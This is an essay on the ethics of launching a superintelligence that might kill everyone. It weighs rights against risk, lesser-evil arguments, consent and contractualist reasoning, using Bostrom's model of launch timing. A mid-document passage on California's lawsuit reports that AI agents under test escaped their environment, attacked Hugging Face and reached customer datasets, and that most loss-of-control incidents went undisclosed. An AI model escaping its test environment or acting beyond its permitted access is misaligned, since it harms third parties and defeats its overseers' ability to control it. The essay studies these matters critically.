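Another approach limits the kind of loss that people may risk, instead of its probability. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle strict enough to rule out the large-scale risks that have led to past catastrophes but not so strict that it halts desirable progress. She explores two versions. One forbids risking a loss that is irreparable in principle because a whole kind of thing would be gone forever. The other forbids risking a harm that could be repaired in principle but that no one could realistically repair.

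A right against certain kinds of harm distinguishes driving from launching something that could kill everyone, and it needs no probability threshold to do so. A road death is permanent for the victim, but other people remain, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would end humankind. This difference also explains why compensation seems so inadequate for the catastrophe, since no one would be left to provide it.

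This version, though, seems to forbid any risk of extinction, however small. It would have ruled out the Trinity test and perhaps the large particle colliders, and it would also rule out waiting ten years and then launching at a 2% risk. It could even block a mission to deflect an asteroid if the mission had a tiny chance of making things worse. Exempting risks below some probability would avoid this, but would bring back the problem of where to set the limit. Extinction can't be repaired, which still seems like a good reason to set that limit far lower for extinction than for other dangers.

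### Preventing a greater evil

An actor might concede that a launch infringes everyone's rights but offer a *lesser-evil justification*, claiming that the launch prevents something much worse. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people even though it will kill one person on another track. Far fewer think a sheriff may frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five others. So saving more people can sometimes justify infringing a right, but not always. A launch looks more like turning the trolley, since the benefit doesn't depend on anyone's death.

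A launch might prevent death from aging and disease, and Decker thinks this completely changes the ethics of launching. He writes that we are all going to die anyway, so extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen."

That argument would also excuse murder, since a murderer only brings forward a death that was going to happen. If taking 40 years of life from one person is wrong, it is hard to see why taking 40 years from each of eight billion people would be mere reshuffling. Nor would a launch end death, since people would still eventually die of accidents and infections. Decker can reasonably say that the extra centuries are a huge benefit, but then the years a failed launch would take away must count too.

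Deaths from aging are still a serious evil. If a new virus killed as many people as old age does, governments would treat it as the worst emergency in history. Death is no better for the person dying because aging is natural. So an actor could reasonably count preventing these deaths as a reason to launch. It is harder to say whether that reason is strong enough to override people's right not to be endangered.

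Launching the AI now clearly doesn't meet the conditions for a lesser-evil justification when the alternative is to wait ten years. The harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and here it is slightly smaller. If it succeeded, launching now would save the roughly 620 million people who would otherwise die during the wait, but it would kill about 650 million more people in expectation than launching later at a 2% risk. There must also be no less dangerous way to prevent the evil. Waiting is a less dangerous way, and using more limited AI for medical research might be another.

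The case is stronger if the only alternative is never to launch, because then everyone alive would miss the chance of a far longer life. But suppose a chemist could add a compound to a town's water that had a 10% chance of killing all 10,000 residents and a 90% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. Even though the compound would greatly raise every resident's life expectancy, the police should stop her if she were about to add it without telling anyone.

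Part of the reason is that she could ask the residents first. The bystander has only seconds to turn the trolley and can't ask the six people on the tracks. Aging kills slowly enough to leave time to ask, and people can waive their right against a risk if they want the benefit. A lesser-evil justification therefore has to explain why the actor should decide for people who could decide for themselves, and it isn't enough to say that they might refuse.

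### What the law can do before anyone is hurt

The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if no injury follows. The roulette player is plainly guilty. A launch is a harder case because the code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable. A 10% risk is substantial, but a court would still have to decide whether the chance of much longer lives justified it.

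Civil courts usually impose liability only after someone has been hurt. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability depends on harm, then imposing a risk, in the statistical sense that regulators use, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

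*Strict liability* makes it easier to win such a suit. A company that carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Florida included a strict liability claim when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The threat of such claims gives companies a reason to prevent accidents they would survive, but no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no courts to hear a claim.

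A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurs, so it is the remedy that matters most for a launch. California is asking for one, among other things, in a suit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

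The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

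California relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The other lets the state act against a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The second law comes close to a legal right not to be endangered. The state argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from companies' unsafe experiments, and it objects to the danger of future escapes as well as the damage already done.

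But the state can point to an actual attack on a company as well as to risk, which makes its case much easier than one against a developer whose models had never escaped. The opponents of the Large Hadron Collider had no such incident to show a court.

OpenAI disputes the suit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes a newsletter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety."

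The case is at the complaint stage, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court finds a very large number of violations. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The injunction it seeks could matter more, because it could change how the company tests its next models before they do any damage.

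## Whether people have consented, or could

People can waive their right against a risk if they want the benefit that comes with it, and their consent can change the nature of the act. MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, notes that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. If everyone alive freely agreed to a launch at a 10% risk, it would be hard to say whose rights the actor had infringed.

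Nobody has asked people whether they consent. In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would be wondering "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, OpenAI never created the board.

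### The medical standard

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's agreement to an operation counts only if she is capable of making the decision, her doctors tell her what is relevant, she understands it, and she agrees voluntarily. She must also be free to say no.

Courts have used different standards for how much a doctor has to disclose, but probably none would let a doctor omit a 10% risk of death. Nobody knows the risk of a real launch, but that doesn't seem to rule out valid consent. Volunteers can validly consent to take a new drug whose side effects are still unknown, as long as the researchers don't hide that. A developer could likewise disclose that its experts' estimates of the risk ran from 1% to 50%.

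An AI company seeking consent would also have to disclose the alternatives and its own safety record. Someone offered only a choice between launching now and never launching would not know that waiting ten years might give her about the same life expectancy at a fifth of the risk. If the figures reported in the California case are right, OpenAI had made public only about a third of the occasions on which it lost control of its agents, and a surgeon who disclosed his mishaps that selectively could hardly claim that his patients were informed.

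*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorizing, not just be told about it, and people in drug trials often don't. They overestimate the benefits, underestimate the risks, and forget that they might get a placebo. People who hear about 1,400-year lives might similarly assume that the treatments would reach them. Some philosophers think that a clear explanation and a fair chance to understand it are enough, even if the person doesn't fully understand.

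In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) says that actual consent is impossible to obtain for decisions that affect large numbers of people. But asking everyone is more feasible than getting everyone to agree. About six billion people are aged 15 or over. Spending ten minutes with each of them to explain a launch and ask for consent would take a billion hours, which 50,000 people working full time could manage in ten years. Even if 99.99% of those asked said yes, 600,000 would still have refused.

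People's agreement to a launch of superintelligence wouldn't be worthless just because they were desperate. Some philosophers think that a person with no decent alternative can't consent voluntarily, and the alternative to superintelligence may be death from old age. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rich patient who will die unless she takes a very unpleasant drug. Her consent is surely valid, or doctors could hardly treat anyone who was dying. Agreement to a launch would be more suspect if whoever was launching it had made people desperate. For example, if a company could already cure cancer with a more limited AI but would release the cure only if the world accepted the launch, its offer would look a lot like a threat.

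A launch clearly doesn't meet the last condition, the freedom to refuse, because people who say no face the same risk as people who say yes. They couldn't withdraw afterwards either. That alone might not matter, since a heart patient can't undo an operation, but the patient could have avoided its risks by refusing beforehand.

A developer also cannot ignore a refusal because the person misunderstood the odds. A doctor needs informed consent to operate, but must usually respect a refusal even if it is uninformed. The encyclopedia describes a competent adult who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake. Doctors may not restrain him and operate, even if there is no time to correct him. So if most people would refuse a launch, as Häggström expects, a developer cannot justify it on the grounds that they would accept if they understood it better.

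### Consent by using, buying or staying

People sometimes consent without saying anything, as when a patient holds out her arm for a blood test. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release, and many people now pay for AI products. They can read in the news that the companies hope to build superintelligence and that some of the people in charge are afraid of it. One could argue that customers who keep paying have accepted the project and even funded it.

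But the patient knows what the needle is for, and by holding out her arm she agrees only to the injection. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a letter has likewise agreed only to have the letter corrected. Many users also feel they have little choice, because their employers expect them to use AI or their competitors already do. And the argument doesn't apply to people who don't use AI. If half the world used chatbots, a launch would still endanger the four billion people who didn't. A user who changed her mind and cancelled her subscription would remain exposed to the risk.

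Another approach is to infer consent from the risks people take elsewhere in life. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong calls this implied consent, where people who have accepted one technology count as having accepted another with a similar level of risk. Wages and prices can also be evidence of the risks people accept. Suppose a builder takes a job with an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death because it pays $100 more. At that rate, he would want $1 million for a 10% risk. If the treatments that a launch would bring were worth more than that to the builder, the actor responsible could claim that the builder had in effect agreed to the launch.

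The builder would be right to find this absurd, because he agreed to a small risk that he could end by quitting, and the launch would be 10,000 times as dangerous. People often demand far more money per unit of risk as the risk grows, and some would not accept a 10% chance of death for any amount. Wong adds the political objection that if experts can infer everyone's consent from measurements of risk, they can make decisions for the public without involving it.

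Followers of John Locke hold that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. This is fairly plausible when leaving is easy. Someone who could easily move abroad, but stays after her country builds nuclear power stations, has in a way accepted them. But David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that many people can't afford to leave. He thought that saying they consent by staying was like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Even the rich couldn't escape the risk from a launch by moving, because it would endanger people everywhere.

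### What a reasonable person would agree to

Doctors may treat an unconscious stranger partly because a reasonable person would want them to. The actor in the launch example could similarly argue that launching now would greatly raise the average person's life expectancy, so anyone thinking clearly would agree to it if the alternative were never to launch. This is *hypothetical consent*, which Wong considers perhaps the easiest kind to put into practice because it doesn't require asking anyone.

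The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed on Monday.

Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. If a rational person would agree to the launch because it gives her a longer expected life, then the real justification is the longer life, which Bostrom's calculation already includes.

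The philosopher David Enoch defends a different version of hypothetical consent, which depends on a person's own deep commitments. If a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and without a card refusing blood, it seems to matter what *she* would say about a transfusion, and not just what most patients would say. This version isn't redundant, but it doesn't help the actor much. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can protect a person's interest in having a life that fits her commitments, but not her interest in having the final say over it. Even if a launch suited everyone's values, somebody else would have made the decision.

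Wong doubts that people with conflicting but reasonable ideas of a good life could all accept the same hypothetical agreement. Some people would love to live for 1,400 years, while others believe that a life should end. People who want the same things can also differ in how cautious they are. Even on Bostrom's model, someone cautious enough about her own life gains nothing from a launch at a 10% risk. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, so not every rational person would agree.

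The comparison with the unconscious patient also fails because most people can be asked what they want. Doctors guess at a patient's wishes only when they can't ask her. People who campaign against superintelligence have already refused, about as clearly as Georgette Malette did with her card.

Some countries presume that people consent to donate their organs after death, but let anyone who objects opt out. Presuming consent also requires some reason to think most people would agree. In a 2026 Pew survey that Truthdig cites, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey didn't ask about a chance of living for centuries, so some of the more concerned half might accept a launch, but a company could hardly cite these answers to justify presuming consent.

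### Deciding for children and the unborn

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and many of them are too young to consent to risking their lives. In medicine, someone else decides for them, usually a parent. Parents may agree to a heart operation with a 10% risk of death if their child will otherwise die soon.

But that authority exists for the child's benefit, and most children are not about to die. Suppose a healthy eight-year-old has a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. She has a 90% chance of reaching the long life if the actor launches now and a 97% chance if the actor waits. A parent who thinks only of her daughter should tell the actor to wait. A parent who is dying herself may be tempted to favor launching now, so parents would not always be reliable proxies.

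Most adults don't need a proxy. They can choose one, as when a patient asks her doctor or a village elder to decide for her, but nobody becomes a proxy just by volunteering. A developer that would profit from the launch would be an especially poor choice.

People who don't exist yet can't choose anyone to decide for them. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that debates about whether descendants consent to inherited genetic changes are confused, so the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict the technology. If Gunderson is right, opponents of launching a risky technology can't object that future people haven't agreed to it. That objection would also rule out having children. But the developer can't claim future people's permission either, however grateful they might later be.

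### A veto for everyone

If none of these substitutes works, perhaps only actual consent is enough. In a 2006 paper, Hansson argued that informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine to projects that affect whole groups. Informed consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment. If everyone affected by a bridge or a power station had a veto, hardly anyone could build one. But any weaker rule, in words Häggström quotes, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks such a rule shouldn't be called informed consent.

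Hansson also argued that a company often can't tell exactly whom a project will affect, so it wouldn't know whom to ask. A launch doesn't have this problem, because it would affect everyone. His most important objection was that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help to work out the alternatives. This objection applies strongly to a launch, because an actor who asked the world to vote yes or no on launching now would already have decided, without asking, how much to spend on safety and who would get the treatments.

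The veto dilemma may be less severe for superintelligence than for bridges. People could have vetoes over only the few projects that carry a serious risk of killing everyone, so roads and power stations would go ahead as usual. The main difficulty is that a veto could also lead to deaths, because one healthy 25-year-old could block a launch that millions of dying people wanted.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective consent against the veto objection. He thinks vetoes suit some collective decisions, and that in the others each person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. For instance, it would be odd for a landowner to veto the use of land that means nothing to her when other people need it to survive.

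His proposal works well when the stakes differ, as when a dam would flood some people's homes and slightly lower other people's electricity bills. But a launch puts everyone's life at stake, and so does the decision not to launch, if the medical hopes are sound. Giving people power in proportion to their stakes would therefore come close to giving them equal votes, and the people who lost the vote would not have consented.

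Swedish law lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory, so a company that wants to build one has to win over the community that would live beside it. The veto belongs to the group, so a resident who objects still gets the repository if the municipality accepts it, though she can at least move to another town.

### Altering the climate for everyone

Häggström suggests that the closest precedent in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The spraying would affect the whole world, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, researchers should notify and consult the people affected wherever possible, and ideally get their informed consent in advance.

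Wong finds serious problems with explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to geoengineering. But he thinks critics have been too quick to assume that only explicit consent counts. He traces that assumption to an ideal of democracy in which the people affected take part directly in decisions. Someone who prefers to leave decisions to elected representatives might accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that make them. This explains why people disagree about which kind of consent to require, but on any view of democracy, an actor who has asked people and heard them say yes has stronger consent than one who has only imagined their answer.

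In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as one of the ethical guidelines for geoengineering research. By 2013, as Wong reports, they had given up on the medical version of consent. They argued instead that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that others may override the objections of those who contributed most to the emissions that solar geoengineering is meant to counteract. This has some appeal, since people who cause a problem have little standing to forbid the remedy, but it doesn't apply to a launch that aims to end aging, because the people who refuse did not cause aging.

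### One patient or eight billion

Bostrom says that everything his heart patient has to weigh, such as her tolerance for risk, has a clear parallel in the decision to launch. But these are facts about one person, and doctors defer to her because it is her life. In a launch, one actor would have to choose a single date and level of risk for everyone, whether cautious or reckless, dying or newborn. The comparison treats humanity as one patient, even though some people can object to a risk that the rest want to take.

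A closer comparison is a ward of 100 heart patients and a machine that can only operate on all of them at once, with a 10% chance of killing them all. Sixty patients want the operation and forty refuse. If the surgeon switches the machine on, he operates on forty people against their will, as the surgeon in *Mulloy* did to one. If he leaves it off, the sixty will die of a disease he could probably have cured, because the other forty refused.

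The sixty have a serious grievance, which critics who talk only about the missing consent tend to overlook. But they are asking for a treatment that the surgeon can give them only by endangering others, whereas the forty are asking him to leave them alone. We don't normally think that one patient's need entitles a doctor to risk another patient's life.

The best counterexample is public health, where governments change traffic rules in ways that affect who dies on the roads, and quarantine people during epidemics, without each citizen's consent. But a new traffic rule adds very little to anyone's risk, and a quarantine protects other people from the person it confines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for full informed consent grows when the risk is larger, when the values involved are more controversial, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest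 and less supervision. All of these factors would strengthen the need for consent if a private company were about to launch a superintelligence.

The surgeon could instead look for a treatment that he can give to one patient at a time. If more limited AI could produce drugs against aging, the people who wanted them could take the risk and everyone else could decline, so ordinary informed consent would be possible again. As long as there is a reasonable hope of such drugs, it is hard to see why the forty should have to go through the machine.

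If only actual consent can permit a grave risk, a launch is wrong as long as one competent person refuses, even if we wait ten years and launch at a 2% risk. Few writers go this far. Even Häggström calls a requirement of unanimity "a bit much" and would settle for a solid majority. But a majority can't consent for the minority. At most it can have the authority to decide for them, and that authority needs a separate defense.

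MacLean thought consent was the most promising way to justify risks that a central authority imposes, and that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency were unlikely to succeed. He also thought actual consent was impossible on a large scale, so he turned to other kinds of consent, each able to justify more decisions than the last but also more controversial. For a launch, the available substitutes seem too weak to replace permission. If a launch can be right at all, the reason must hold even for people who have refused. Wong similarly argues that even when a geoengineering project is legitimate in general, the people it puts at risk are still individually owed a moral justification.

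## Whether the gamble can be justified to each person

People who have refused a risk, or were never asked about it, can demand an explanation of why they should bear it, which a patient who has agreed to an operation doesn't need. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his version of contractualism around such demands. He holds that an act must rest on principles that nobody affected could reasonably reject.

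Curran explains that two rules limit what people can reasonably reject. First, a person may complain only about what a principle does to her, not about, say, the total suffering in the world. Second, people may not add their complaints together. Contractualists compare individual complaints, and the strongest one decides the matter.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann however many people had headaches, because nobody's headache is as bad as her death. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits, would let her die if that spared enough people a headache.

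This works well when the outcome is known. But nobody knows whether a launch will kill anyone, so it's unclear how strong a complaint each person has against a 10% risk. Some contractualists judge the complaint by each person's prospects beforehand, and others by how people fare in the possible outcomes.

### A million children and a trapped miner

Johann Frick invented the case that both sides discuss most. In it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyze one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of no protection. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

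Frick takes the ex ante view and chooses the second vaccine. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, a life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for her, and the second has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. A guardian who cared only about this child would choose the second, and so would every other child's guardian. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they chose the vaccine that gave that child the better prospects.

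An ex post contractualist focuses on the fact that some children are practically certain to die. A child who dies loses far more than a child who can't use one leg, so the ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine and leaves a million children partly paralyzed. Scanlon defended the ex post view in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article.

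The legal scholar Barbara Fried rejects both views in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She argues that the ex post view forbids almost everything. Building a bridge to ease traffic, for example, is likely to kill a worker or two, and a worker who could foresee his own death would reject any principle that allowed it. The ex ante view avoids this problem, but she thinks it usually gives the same answers as adding up everyone's benefits, which is the method contractualists wanted to avoid. If risks and benefits are evenly spread, whatever is best for each person's prospects is also roughly best in total.

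Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a vaccine that is sure to save 999,000 children and sure to fail for 1,000 others because of their genes. If the doctors know which children it will fail to save, an ex ante contractualist rejects this vaccine in favor of the one that paralyzes a leg. But if the doctors tested every child and then lost the results, each child would again have a 99.9% chance of recovery as far as anyone knew, so the vaccine would become acceptable. Frick allows something similar when a test could identify the children but would cost too much.

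In a harsher example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. You have to choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong boxes, slightly disfiguring the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her complaint is the strongest and you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. If an unharmed life counts as 10, a slightly disfigured life as 9.5 and death as 0, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So an ex ante contractualist has to let someone die to spare 25 people a minor injury.

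Rüger takes this as a reason to prefer a revised ex post view. But all 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the weak box if they cared only about themselves, and it is hard to explain to them why they should not get what they want. The example does show that an ex ante justification depends on what people could have known. An actor shouldn't be able to improve his justification by choosing not to find out who will be hurt.

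*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting each person's complaint by the objective risk of harm, rather than by a probability that reflects our ignorance. This could matter a great deal for superintelligence, because by the time an actor is ready to launch, the system probably either has dangerous goals or doesn't. Most of the 10% risk may therefore reflect what the actor doesn't know about the system. On this proposal, each person's complaint would then have either nearly full strength or almost none, and the actor couldn't find out which before launching.

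Frick's best example in support of the ex ante view is a trapped miner named Jones. Rescuing him would use money that could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety measures would save two lives on average. Frick argues that we should rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and none of the others can complain of more than two percentage points of extra risk. He thinks the ex post view wrongly favors the safety measures, because Scanlon counts the complaints when the strongest on each side are equal, and two deaths outnumber one.

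Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist needn't treat the two deaths as certain, because the chance that the safety measures would save at least two people is only about 60%. He also notes that if there were 1,000 other miners, the measures would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that at some such number we should let Jones die. Frick needs a separate principle about overall well-being to reach this result. Rüger argues that ex post contractualists could add the same principle whenever their view gives a bad answer, and that a theory needing such help is not worth much on its own. This last criticism seems too harsh, because most people care about both Jones's desperate situation and the number of other miners.

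### When everyone dies or nobody does

In the vaccination case, the ex post objection is that about 1,000 children die so that the others can use both legs. The actor could truthfully say that a launch would not sacrifice anyone for anyone else, because it kills nobody if it succeeds and leaves no survivors to benefit from the deaths if it fails.

A different launch might give each person an independent 10% risk of death. Each person's prospects would be the same as before, so an ex ante contractualist sees no difference. But this launch would almost certainly kill about 800 million people, while the other 7.2 billion went on to live for centuries. On the ex post view, those who die have full-strength complaints. In the original launch, everyone's complaint about dying counts for only a tenth as much, because Curran discounts it by the 90% chance that nobody dies.

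So the launch that would leave most people alive is much harder to justify ex post than the one that might kill everyone. This is partly reasonable, since the survivors of the first launch would owe their long lives to a process they knew would kill 800 million others. But a danger should not become easier to justify because it would kill everyone. On this view, an actor who could choose between the two designs would have a reason to pick the one in which everyone lives or dies together.

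A ten-year wait, by contrast, is practically certain to bring many separate deaths, roughly 620 million in all. Most of those people would have had a 90% chance of a very long life if the actor had launched at once, so their complaints against waiting are almost at full strength. The complaint against launching now is that it adds eight percentage points of extinction risk. If the ex post view treats deaths from aging and deaths from a launch alike, it favors launching now, even though it seemed much the stricter view in the vaccination case.

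Someone could refuse to discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is. In a passage that Fried quotes, Scanlon suggests starting with the heaviest burden a principle could impose and asking whether it gives a person reason to reject the principle. A failed launch would take decades from people, which certainly gives them a reason. But a decision never to launch could take more than 1,300 years from someone who would otherwise have received the treatments. Ignoring probabilities therefore doesn't rule out a launch unless being killed counts for far more than missing a cure.

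### A ten-year-old and an 85-year-old

Fried's claim that the ex ante view amounts to adding up benefits assumes that people's risks and benefits are much the same. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, which deals with routine risks, notes that some cases can't be split into identical individual gambles the way Frick splits the vaccination case. A launch can't be split this way either, because people of different ages have very different chances of surviving a delay. Fried quotes the contractualist Rahul Kumar, who holds that principles must be justifiable to each person "from her own point of view, with no informational restrictions." An actor therefore can't justify a launch to an old man by citing the average person's prospects, because everybody knows that he is old.

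Suppose a ten-year-old has a 99.8% chance of surviving the next ten years and an 85-year-old has a 25% chance. After a successful launch, both would get the same treatments and have 1,400 years left on average. Their expected remaining years are as follows.

| Option | Ten-year-old | 85-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at a 10% risk | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Wait ten years, then launch at a 2% risk | About 1,380 | About 350 |
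| Never launch | About 70 | About 6 |

If the actor waits, the child can expect about 1,370 years (0.998 × 0.98 × 1,400), plus the ten years of waiting. The 85-year-old can expect 343 years (0.25 × 0.98 × 1,400), plus about five years during the wait.

If the only alternative is never to launch, both gain a great deal from launching now, so neither has a complaint on the ex ante view unless they are extremely cautious or care about more than their own years. But if waiting is possible, the child can complain that launching now gives her 120 fewer expected years than waiting would. The actor can't answer her by saying that she is still better off than if nobody had ever built superintelligence. A surgeon who used a dangerous method when a safer one was available couldn't defend himself by saying that the patient would have died without an operation.

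Frick's argument from each person's interests doesn't settle the choice among all three options. It relies on what Rüger calls the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which is that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any other option does. No option does this, because launching now is best for the 85-year-old and waiting is best for the child.

So an ex ante contractualist has to compare their complaints. The 85-year-old loses 910 expected years if the actor waits, more than seven times what the child loses if the actor launches now. If expected years measure the strength of a complaint, his is stronger and the actor should launch now. And since an ex ante contractualist doesn't add complaints together, one such man would prevail against the world's roughly two billion children. He is in the same position as Jones, who prevails against the other miners because none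 of them has as much at stake.

This is hard to accept. In the launch example, waiting is better than launching now for anyone with more than about a 91% chance of surviving ten years. In a rich country, people fall below that level at around age 60, and most people in the world are much younger. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues, against the most popular versions of both views, that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people rather than certain harm to a few. If the number of people affected can matter in this way, as Frick conceded for the larger mine, two billion children should be able to outweigh one old man. But they would also have to outweigh several hundred million other old people, and when Bostrom's model is corrected to use actual death rates, the totals for launching now and waiting are almost equal.

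A compromise date would not give the child much more time. If the risk falls steadily over the ten years, waiting about five years gives the most expected years in total. But a contractualist who wants to keep the stronger of these two complaints as weak as possible would wait only eight or nine months. Each month of waiting takes much more from the 85-year-old than it gives the child, so even a short delay makes his complaint as strong as hers.

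The child's complaint has one advantage that expected years don't capture, which is that she objects to being endangered, while the 85-year-old objects to not being rescued sooner. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs, so they must regard a complaint about being killed as much stronger than a complaint about not being saved. If it is about eight times as strong, the child's complaint prevails. Nobody knows the right ratio, and it may not be fixed. But anyone who says that launching now is justifiable to each person has to explain to the child why she should face an extra eight percentage points of risk so that somebody else can be cured in time.

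### Whether the worse off should come first

Bostrom thinks these conflicts of interest strengthen the case for speed. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a position called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that if we accept it, the best launch date is probably earlier than if everyone's interests counted equally.

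Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't make up for people's shorter lives there, and so doesn't give poor people a reason to favor waiting. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in the average number of years people have left is much smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

That may be true on average, but it does little to justify the gamble to a poor 10- or 20-year-old. In the launch example, someone with a 98% chance of surviving the next ten years does better if the actor waits, even if her present life is so hard that those ten years are worth nothing to her. Poverty gives her a reason to prefer speed only if she also cares much less about distant years than about the next few, because ten years of poverty then matter a great deal. So in this example the priority argument applies mostly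 to the old and the sick rather than to the poor.

The argument also depends on whether the old are really worse off than the young, and Bostrom considers four ways to decide this:

- *Remaining years.* People with fewer years left are worse off. This favors the old and an earlier launch.
- *Years already lived.* People who have lived less are worse off. This favors the young and a later launch.
- *Total lifespan.* People whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off, whatever their present age.
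- *A full cup.* Dying before about 70 is bad, but years after that add little.

Bostrom rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the medicine just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal, as the total-lifespan measure implies, or that the 20-year-old's may be slightly stronger.

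The total-lifespan measure gives the child priority in the launch example because, without superintelligence, she can expect to live to about 80, while the 85-year-old can expect to reach 91. Bostrom gets a different result for rich countries. He assumes that ordinary medicine will keep improving, so today's children will live longer than current death rates suggest, and people now aged about 80 will have the shortest total lives. That assumption may well be right, but steady medical progress would also make it safer to wait.

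He also measures how badly off people would be if nobody launched. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) distinguish an ex ante form of prioritarianism from an ex post form. The ex post form gives extra weight to people who fare badly in the possible outcomes. The shortest lives would then include those of children killed in a failed launch, and their deaths would count for more than those of people who die at 90 during a wait. This doesn't rule out an early launch, because the extra weight still has to be balanced against the chance of success, but priority for the worse off no longer clearly favours launching early.

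The full-cup view is the least favorable to a launch. A ten-year-old who would otherwise reach 70 has 60 years left that count. Launching now gives her an expected 0.9 × 60, or 54, of those years, while waiting gives her about 59. The 85-year-old neither loses nor gains anything that counts, because he is already past 70. If years before 70 are all that matter, the actor should never launch.

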